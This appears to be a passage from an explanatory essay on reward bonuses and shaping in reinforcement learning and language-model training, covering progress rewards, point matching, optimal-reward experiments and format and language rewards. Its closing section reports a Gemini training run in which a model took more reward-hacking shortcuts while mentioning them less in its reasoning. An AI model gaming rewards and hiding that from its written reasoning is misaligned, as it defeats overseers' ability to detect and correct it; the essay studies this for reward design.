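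Setlur and colleagues credit each step with the model's own chance of success afterwards plus α times that step's progress, instead of using the full sum. Suppose one step leaves the model with a 30% chance of success and earns 0.3 for progress because the prover can finish that line of argument. Another leaves the model with a 40% chance and earns nothing for progress. With α = 1, the credits are 0.6 and 0.4, so training favours the step that is worse for the model. The full sum would have deducted the 0.3 whenever the model went on to fail. Omitting that deduction loses the guarantee but lets the bonus encourage the model to try approaches it can't yet finish. RND's bonus similarly encouraged the agent to visit new rooms, an effect that GRM cancelled.

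In the full sum, an error in the estimate for an intermediate point cancels, as long as the same estimate counts for both arriving at the point and leaving it. The error remains if each step gets credit only for its own progress. If the estimate for a position is 0.1 too high, the step into it gets 0.1 too much credit and the next step gets 0.1 too little.

The terms of the full sum also stop cancelling if a network predicts each step's progress directly, because its predictions need not add up to the difference between the last value and the first. If the network overrates each restatement by 0.05, twenty restatements add an extra 1 to the sum, the same as the reward for a right answer. If the network also estimates the last value, replacing a check against the known answer, the sum rewards answers the network scores highly, even if they are wrong.

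Setlur and colleagues report that verifiers trained to predict progress gave accuracy more than 6% higher than a learned score for the whole answer, with five to six times the sample efficiency. Earlier automated process rewards had gained only 1 to 2%. The experiments used Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters.

### Matching points in a reference solution

The case for rewarding partial success is strongest on long problems. If a model gets each of 24 steps right 80% of the time, it gets all of them right only about 0.5% of the time. In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) reward such a model for reaching the intermediate results of a known solution.

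One of their problems asks how many adult animals live in Beverly Forest. Its reference solution has four points: Pine Ridge has 4 eagles, Beverly Forest has 8, the forest's total is therefore 8, and the answer appears in the required format. Each segment of the model's text earns a reward equal to the number of new points it reaches. Repeating a point earns nothing, for the same reason that the program in the 1999 grid couldn't collect a flag twice.

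This count alone would favour copying the reference. A model that reached the first three points and then failed would earn 3, while one that found the answer by another route might earn 1. Fu and colleagues therefore add *shortcutting*, which counts a point as reached once the solution has reached every point that depends on it. The final answer depends on all the other points, so reaching it by any route earns the full 4.

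This reward provably has the same optimal policies as a reward for right answers alone, if some policy reaches the right answer with probability 1. The segment rewards telescope to the number of points reached by the end. If there are n points, the total is n only when the answer is right, so a policy averages n only if it always answers correctly.

Without this proviso, point matching can give a higher average reward to a policy that never solves the problem than to one that sometimes does. Suppose the best available policy solves a ten-point problem 30% of the time and otherwise reaches two points, for an average of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4. A policy that never solves it but always reaches eight points averages 8.

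The 1999 theorem rules this out by requiring a final potential of zero. Fu and colleagues deliberately keep the final potential of failed attempts because it is the partial credit. Point matching is therefore closer to a format bonus, which can also mislead a model that rarely succeeds.

Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the proposition does not cover their real maths experiments. When the length limit is too short to finish a problem, maximising partial progress is optimal. The proof also assumes an accurate count of points, but in these experiments another language model did the counting. Finally, the proof concerns the total for a whole answer, while their main method assigns different credit to each segment. A segment that helps the model reach a later point may therefore get no credit for it.

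Partial credit still helped most where right answers were rare. The table shows success rates for a 1.7-billion-parameter model on synthetic problems that need 8, 16 or 24 operations.

| Training reward | 8 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Right answers only | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Logical correctness of each segment | 32.9% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
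| Points, one total per answer | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Points, separate credit per segment | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

Dividing by the spread of rewards, as GRPO normally does, cut the result at 24 operations from 19.1% to 7.1%. Leaving out the added reward for a right answer cut it to 6.3%.

On a set of very hard maths problems, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with at most 4,096 tokens per answer solved 3.5% when later given 16,384 tokens, compared with 0.4% after ordinary GRPO. The version without shortcutting solved 2.1%. But when the training limit was 8,192 tokens, the version without shortcutting did about as well (4.1% against 3.9%), so shortcutting, which the proof needs, didn't always help. Fu and colleagues also found that the longer limit encouraged the model to guess early and stop reasoning. They suggest it had begun to earn the reward for right answers and was hurrying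 to finish within the limit.

### The price of scoring steps

Estimating progress takes extra computation, which isn't counted when methods are compared after the same number of training updates. Singh and colleagues measured this computation in 1,668 runs on six small models. Their *Monte-Carlo reward* splits each answer into six segments, samples four continuations from each of the five cuts, and credits each segment with the change in the share of continuations that succeed. The model in training is its own prover, so the main benefit should be less noisy updates.

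On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, that benefit was real but required generating many more tokens. After equal numbers of updates, training with the Monte-Carlo reward gave accuracy 1.5 points higher than GRPO with a reward for right answers only. But 91% of the generated tokens went on continuations, so with the same number of tokens, Monte-Carlo training made only 50 updates, compared with 584 for ordinary GRPO, and finished 14.3 points behind. At equal training time the gap was smaller, at 7.8 points, because generating a continuation takes less time than training on an answer.

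The size of the gap depends on the set-up. The limit of 380 tokens cut off 73% of the model's first answers, so both methods partly taught the model to finish in time. With a limit of 768 tokens, the deficit at equal tokens fell to 6.6 points. Sampling one continuation per cut instead of four also narrowed it. When Singh and colleagues gave four versions of the step reward as much training time as ordinary GRPO, none beat it, and the two closest were 1.1 points behind.

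Another method used less compute by predicting each partial solution's chance of success from the model's internal activity, without generating continuations. It came within 2 points of ordinary GRPO at equal tokens. Selecting problems the model was predicted to solve about half the time helped more, adding 1.7 points on one model and 0.8 on another, although ordinary GRPO with a higher initial learning rate came within half a point of both results.

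These results don't settle whether Setlur and colleagues' method is worth the compute it requires. The equal-compute comparisons didn't include a separately trained progress verifier, and they covered only models with up to 4 billion parameters.

### The right direction, too far

The computation required doesn't explain every failure. In a separate study, Singh and colleagues gave both methods the same number of updates and varied the weight of the Monte-Carlo reward. With weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, accuracy was within 3 points of ordinary GRPO's. With a weight of 5, it was 12.4 points lower.

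They also checked whether the reward was pushing the model in the wrong direction. At several stages of training, they compared the update it produced with a separate estimate of the direction that would improve the model's chance of success, leaving out any part that rescoring whole answers could produce. On their measure of similarity, 1 means the two directions are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. In the run with the high weight, the similarity never fell below 0.969, while accuracy dropped from 25% to 12%.

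The model's answers stayed within 1% of the length of those in the low-weight runs, so it wasn't padding them either. But it chose words much more randomly, and its probabilities moved about thirty times as far from those of the original model, by a standard measure of distance. Singh and colleagues consider this consistent with *over-optimisation*, meaning that training pushed the reward past the point where it helped.

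Steps in the right direction can still lead to a bad result if they are too large. Someone who starts 1 metre from a line and always steps towards it, but goes 2.4 times the remaining distance, ends up 1.4 metres away on the other side, then 1.96 metres away, and keeps getting further from it. Checking the direction of a bonus therefore doesn't replace choosing its weight and measuring accuracy during training.

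In a control experiment, Singh and colleagues shuffled the step scores within each answer, which kept their sizes but removed their direction. With a weight of 4, the real scores did 7.4 points more damage than the shuffled ones, perhaps because consistent pushes add up while random ones largely cancel.

The training recipe probably made the damage worse. Its learning rate was ten times that of the equal-compute studies, and over longer runs the higher rate harmed every method tested, including ordinary GRPO. The loss of 12.4 points comes from eight runs of one 1.5-billion-parameter model, so a weight of 5 may be safe with a lower learning rate or a larger model.

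## Whether a bonus is a different kind of error from a wrong weight

The Monte-Carlo step reward did little harm at a weight of 1 but lowered accuracy by 12.4 points at a weight of 5. On that evidence, a misleading bonus looks like a case of misweighting, which means giving the right goals the wrong relative importance. If so, designers need a better way to choose the weight β, rather than a separate concept of a bonus.

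### The case for one kind of error

The argument has four premises.

1. The task reward R is a weighted sum of everything the designer wants.
2. Anything the designer doesn't want for itself has a weight of zero in that sum, so R is the same as R + 0 × F.
3. The proxy reward R + βF therefore has the same terms as R, and differs only in the weight of F.
4. A proxy with the right terms and the wrong weights is misweighted.

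If all four hold, every bonus with a non-zero β is a misweighting.

The column of squares from the first section supports this view. Suppose the designer wants the program to reach the bottom but also slightly values the middle square, at 0.001 per visit. The proxy reward is 0.2 per visit. This is clearly a wrong weight, and it leads the program to step on and off the middle square forever, for a true return of 0.005 instead of 0.811. Now suppose the designer places no value on the middle square. The proxy and the program's behaviour stay the same, and the loss changes from 0.806 to 0.81. It would be odd if such a small difference turned one kind of error into another.

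### What the definition requires

The fourth premise leaves out a condition in Pan and colleagues' definition of misweighting, that the proxy and the true reward must "capture the same desiderata". If a designer gives novelty a weight of zero in the true reward, novelty isn't one of the desiderata, so a proxy with a novelty bonus contains something that the true reward lacks.

Their labels follow this reading. They classed both the shooting penalty in Riverraid and a COVID-19 proxy that left out a political cost as ontological errors. On the argument above, both are wrong weights, because one proxy raised the penalty's weight from zero and the other cut the political cost's weight to zero.

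The Riverraid case is weaker evidence than it looks, because the proxy also rewarded survival in place of the game's score. It was meant to produce what the paper called a "pacifist run", so the penalty wasn't a single term added to an otherwise correct reward. The COVID-19 proxy is a clearer example of a weight set to zero.

Other kinds of error would also count as wrong weights under this argument. A proxy that rewards average speed instead of short commutes could be described as giving commutes a weight of 0 and speed a weight of 1, both of them wrong. Monitoring only a city's highways could likewise be described as giving local streets a weight of 0. Whether an error counted as a wrong weight would then depend mainly on how many features someone had listed.

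These replies show that a bonus doesn't fit the definition of misweighting, but someone could widen the definition, and the example of the middle square would still support the wider one. A bonus doesn't fit the ontological label well either, since nobody uses novelty as a measure of winning a boat race. To show that a bonus is a separate kind of error, one has to find something besides its absence from R that sets it apart.

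### Would a perfect learner need the term?

One way to tell whether a reward term is a bonus or expresses a goal is to imagine training a perfect learner on the reward without that term. This learner doesn't know its environment at first, but it starts with accurate probabilities for what it may encounter, makes the best possible use of every experience and has unlimited computing power. If it would still do what the designer wants, the term is a bonus; otherwise, the term expresses a goal.

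A penalty for harsh acceleration is part of the goal, because without it a perfect learner would accelerate harshly whenever that got it to its destination sooner. A novelty bonus is meant only to help learning. A perfect learner would explore as much as the task made worthwhile and then win the race, even without the bonus.

The right weight for a goal therefore depends on what people want, such as how many extra minutes of commuting they would accept to avoid a tonne of carbon, and it is the same whatever program drives the cars. The best training weight for a bonus depends on the learner, and it is zero only if the learner needs no help.

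Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, build this dependence into a definition. Their setup has an agent, a set of environments and a measure of fitness, which corresponds to the task reward. The *optimal reward* is the one that leads to the highest average fitness when the agent learns from it. A different agent in the same environments may have a different optimal reward.

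They tested the idea on a Q-learning program in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The program gained 1 point of fitness for each step on which it wasn't hungry, and nothing for drinking. But it couldn't eat while thirsty, and after a drink its thirst returned with a probability of 0.1 per step. They tried 3,240 reward functions on the program, which had a lifetime of 75,000 steps.

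| Condition | Fitness gained | Best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

The first two rows differ by 0.04, which is in effect a penalty for thirst. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-only reward included such a penalty, and fitness was highest when the penalty was 0.04. Some of the other rewards favored not being thirsty so strongly that the program drank too often and ate too little. Singh and colleagues tuned the learning rate and the amount of random exploration separately for each reward, so poor settings are unlikely to explain the gap.

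The true weight of thirst here is zero, because water has no fitness value. Yet reducing the penalty from 0.04 to zero lowered fitness in the experiment. If a bonus were just a goal with the wrong weight, this change would have corrected the error. A perfect learner would lose nothing from the change, since it would work out that it has to drink to eat.

Singh and colleagues also warn that the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic reward is difficult to make precise. The perfect-learner test makes a different distinction, under which a penalty for thirst is a bonus in this world even though it has nothing to do with curiosity. But the test only works if the task reward is fixed. For an animal, even eating is only a means to reproduction, so eating is a goal or a bonus depending on whether the task reward is for eating or for reproduction.

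### Limits that lift and limits that stay

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested how the best weight changes as a learner gets closer to perfect. Their program moved through three dead-end corridors, looking for a worm that reappeared at the end of another corridor each time it was eaten. The designer wanted the program to eat as many worms as possible. The program chose its moves by planning a fixed number of steps ahead, and eight steps were always enough to reach the worm.

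The bonus was 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the program last took the same action in the same place. Repeating an action after one step earned 0, and repeating it after ten steps earned 0.9. Sorg and colleagues searched for the best weights separately at each planning depth.

At depth 0, the program moved at random, so no reward could help it. At depth 8 or more, the task reward alone was optimal. Between these depths, the bonus helped a great deal, in some cases as much as planning two steps further ahead. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that the same pattern holds more widely, so that added rewards help less as designers become able to build less limited agents.

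This doesn't mean a bonus should always fade during training. In a second experiment, the program could plan any distance ahead but could see the worm only when they were on the same square. It also had no memory of which corridors it had just searched.

| Program | Worms per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.0086 |
| Random moves | 6.0 |
| Best reward with the bonus | 74.5 |
| No such limits (tracks where the worm could be) | 115.3 |

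The best reward gave eating a weight of 0.147 and the bonus a weight of 0.989, almost seven times as much. More training wouldn't have reduced the need for the bonus, because the worm kept moving and the program's memory never improved. Sorg and colleagues point out that some limits make it optimal to keep exploring forever. Training makes a bonus unnecessary only if it removes the limit that the bonus makes up for.

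One learner can have limits of both kinds. In a third experiment, the grid had a dark room containing two squares that the program couldn't tell apart, so its model of the room was always wrong. With the task reward alone, the program kept going in and out of the room and ate 13.8 worms per 1,000 steps. The best reward had a small bonus for rarely tried actions, which shrank with experience. It also had a large penalty, which did not shrink, for places where the model's predictions kept failing. With this reward, the program avoided the room and ate 89.5 worms per 1,000 steps, close to the 90.3 eaten by the best program that stayed out of the room.

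The same weights also worked well in another grid, where a fan pushed the program around in a way its model couldn't represent. That fits the idea that the weights depend more on the learner's limits than on the particular place. A test on Acrobot, a jointed arm that has to swing its tip above a line, fits it less well. Sorg and colleagues varied how finely the learner divided up positions and speeds, and found that about the same reward was best at every setting, so the best weight doesn't change every time the learner does.

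Finding these weights required running each learner repeatedly in simulation and scoring it on the designer's goal. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues call such results "weak mitigation" because they show only that a better reward exists.

### A wrong estimate instead of a wrong preference

If a bonus doesn't express what the designer wants, it must be wrong about something else when it misleads. *BAMDP Shaping* offers an answer based on what a perfect learner would expect to earn. Let V(s, h) be its expected return in state s when it has the experience h, and let h₀ be no experience at all. Then

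V(s, h) = [V(s, h) − V(s, h₀)] + V(s, h₀).

The part in brackets is the *value of information*, the extra return the learner expects because of what it has found out. The last term is the *value of opportunity*, which is what the state would be worth to a learner that had found out nothing.

For example, suppose a program is at a junction, and a goal worth 1 is five steps away, equally likely to be to the left or right. With γ = 0.9, a correct guess earns 0.9⁴ = 0.66. After a wrong guess, the program has to walk back and reaches the goal on the fifteenth step, which earns 0.9¹⁴ = 0.23. The junction's value of opportunity is the average, 0.44. If the program has already read a map, it expects 0.66, so the map's information is worth about 0.21. If it has watched static on a television instead, it still expects 0.44, so the information in the static is worth nothing.

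A perfect learner doesn't need a bonus to read the map. If reading takes one step, it raises the learner's expected reward from 0.44 to 0.9 × 0.66 = 0.59, so the task reward is already enough reason to read it. According to *BAMDP Shaping*, commonly used learning algorithms don't account for the value of information, and curiosity bonuses help by substituting for it. But these bonuses also reward watching static, which provides only worthless information.

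That is a mistake about the task, because the designer may have the right preferences and still attach a bonus to information that turns out to be useless. Anyone who knows the task reward and the odds can calculate the map's value of 0.21 and correct the mistake without asking the designer anything more. No such calculation can show how much smooth driving is worth compared with a short commute.

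*BAMDP Shaping* sorts bonuses by whether they stand in for the value of information, the value of the physical state, or both.

| What the bonus corrects | Examples | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The learner undervalues information | Prediction error, visit counts, entropy | The program watches static, or acts too randomly to get anywhere new |
| The learner undervalues a place | Nearness to the goal, possession of the ball | The program circles, or touches the ball over and over |
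| The learner overvalues a risky place | Penalties for surprise or for extreme joint angles | In a safe environment, the program stares at a wall instead of exploring |

This also resolves the example of the middle square. Two designers could give the square the same reward but make different mistakes. One likes the square a little but rewards it too much, which misstates a preference. The other doesn't care about the square itself but rewards it as a sign of progress, and overestimates how much repeated visits help the program reach the goal.

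### The same behaviour from either mistake

One objection to that reply is that training uses only the numbers in the proxy reward, so the designer's reasons for them have no effect. Suppose two companies train a car on the same proxy, with the same large reward for smoothness. One wants a smooth ride but gave it too much weight. The other doesn't care about smoothness, and added the term because early versions of the car swerved too much to learn anything. Both end up with a car that drives at walking pace. Passengers are delayed equally in either car, and inspecting the cars couldn't show which company made which.

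The objection is correct about finished systems. Research on detecting bad policies doesn't use the distinction either. Pan and colleagues built detectors that compare a policy's actions with those of a trusted policy, without information about which kind of error caused any difference. They measured how likely a detector was to give a bad policy a higher score than an acceptable one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

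| Task and kind of error | Detector using average difference | Detector using range of differences |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway merge, misweighting | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Motorway bottleneck, misweighting | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Motorway merge, scope | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Motorway merge, ontological | 52.7% | 71.4% |
| COVID-19, ontological | 45.2% | 88.1% |

Ontological errors look the hardest to catch with the first detector, but one of them is the easiest to catch with the second. The detectors also used different measures of difference. Five tasks are too few to settle whether knowing the kind of error would make detection easier, but they give no reason to think it would.

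The distinction matters when someone has to decide what to change. The second company can drop the smoothness reward once its car has learned to steer, but if the first company dropped it, its car would be fast and give a rough ride.

### Choosing a repair

The earlier sections described four ways to repair a reward: change the weight of a term, fade the term out, give it only on success (gating), or convert it to potential form. Each repair affects a bonus differently from a goal.

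| Repair | If the term is a bonus | If the term is a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Reweight | Tune it against the task reward, and again for a new learner | Find out what trade-off people want |
| Fade | Works once the learner can manage without it | Removes something the designer wants |
| Gate | Stops rewards for failed attempts | Ignores the goal whenever the task fails |
| Convert | Preserves the optimal policy, under the theorem's conditions | Makes the optimal policy ignore the goal |

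The last two can seriously damage a goal. If a collision penalty applies only when the car reaches its destination, a car that crashes on the way receives no penalty. If a designer converts a fuel penalty to potential form, the penalty's total is the same for every route, so the optimal policy may waste any amount of fuel.

An experiment can show whether a learner still needs a reward term, but not whether the designer wants what it rewards. When Forbes and colleagues faded the RND bonus to zero in Montezuma's Revenge, the score collapsed. Novelty was still only an aid to learning, but the program wasn't yet good enough to do without it. Conversely, if the measure of success leaves out passenger comfort, removing a comfort term will appear to do no harm even when the designer wants passengers to be comfortable.

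The difference also determines which repairs a designer can automate. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards*, train a program with weighted bonuses for events such as eating and drinking. As it learns, they repeatedly estimate the direction in which the task reward would push the policy, then adjust the weights so that the bonuses push it in a similar direction. In five test domains, including a version of the hunger-and-thirst world, this method learned faster and performed better than the methods they compared it with. It works because the task reward provides a target for the weights. If the designer doesn't know how much a goal matters, the task reward itself is incomplete and can't provide that target.

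### Entropy bonuses

The perfect-learner test is harder to apply to an entropy bonus, because a designer may want randomness either to help learning or for its own sake. In a single choice between actions with rewards r, the best policy for the proxy gives each action a probability proportional to e^(r/β). If one action earns 1 and the other 0, this policy picks the better one 99.3% of the time at β = 0.2 and 73% of the time at β = 1. A perfect learner would pick it every time, so here entropy is a bonus, and the designer should reduce β as the program learns.

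*BAMDP Shaping* adds that too much randomness hinders even exploration, because a program that acts almost at random is unlikely to reach the distant states where it could learn something new.

Suppose a company wants a writing assistant that suggests ten different titles for an article. A perfect learner trained only on the quality of each title would give the best one ten times. Variety is then part of the goal, and fading out an entropy bonus that rewards it would bring the repetition back. Entropy is a poor measure of variety, though, since ten ways of punctuating the same title can have high entropy. An entropy bonus can both reward variety and help the model explore in the same training run. If it does, the designer should fade out only the part of its weight that exceeds what variety is worth.

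### A format that other software needs

A format can be part of the task even when the reward for it is a bonus. Suppose a language model reads invoices and passes the totals to a payment program that accepts only valid files in a certain format. The right total is useless in an invalid file, but even a perfect learner rewarded only for correct totals might write them in a sentence.

It isn't part of a weighted sum, however. The task reward is 1 if the total is right and the file is valid, and 0 otherwise. No choice of β makes

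(1 if the total is right) + β × (1 if the file is valid)

equal to that, because the sum always gives 1 for a right total in an invalid file. The first premise of the argument for a single kind of error fails here, and a better weight can't fix the proxy. The designer has to multiply the two conditions instead of adding them.

Now suppose the designer does multiply them, but the model rarely produces a valid file, so the designer adds 0.1 for validity. A perfect learner would produce valid files without the extra 0.1, so it is a bonus, and the designer can fade it out while keeping the validity requirement. The test has to apply to each term in the reward, because asking only whether the designer wants good formatting would give the wrong answer here.

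### DeepSeek-R1's language-consistency reward

When DeepSeek trained R1, it added a reward for the share of words in the model's reasoning that were in the target language, because earlier training had produced reasoning that mixed languages. DeepSeek reported that the reward slightly lowered performance but kept it because people found the reasoning easier to read.

The language reward represents a goal, though it looks like a bonus that misled the model if judged only by accuracy. DeepSeek wanted the model to keep to one language, and a perfect learner trained only to give right answers would have no reason to do that. The lost accuracy is the result of pursuing this second goal. Whether the loss was too large is a question about weights, and the answer depends on how much readers value readable reasoning. If nobody were going to read the reasoning, there would be no reason for the goal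 or the reward.

Treating the reward for consistent language as a bonus would also suggest the wrong fix, a gate that gives the reward only when the answer is right. Readers may need clear reasoning most when the answer is wrong and they are looking for the mistake.

Even a reward for a genuine goal can cause the training problem described for format rewards. DeepSeek added its language reward to the accuracy reward, so the problem can occur when every answer in a group is wrong. The perfect-learner test shows whether a term belongs in the reward, but not whether a particular training method will handle it well.

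### A shortcut penalty on written reasoning

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. During training, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the model's solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

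If those features reasonably reflect the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while mentioned hacks fell only from 89 to 80.

A penalty for shortcuts is part of the goal rather than a bonus to help learning, because even a perfect learner would take any shortcut that scored well. The main fault here was that the penalty measured what the model wrote about shortcuts instead of the shortcuts it took. Because these are different quantities, the error is ontological in Pan and colleagues' sense, and changing the weight would not have fixed it. A larger weight would have given the model more incentive to avoid mentioning shortcuts, and a smaller one would have weakened that incentive without penalizing the shortcuts themselves.

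This was a small run and not part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other training. But in a comparable Google run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grader, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Google gives the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.
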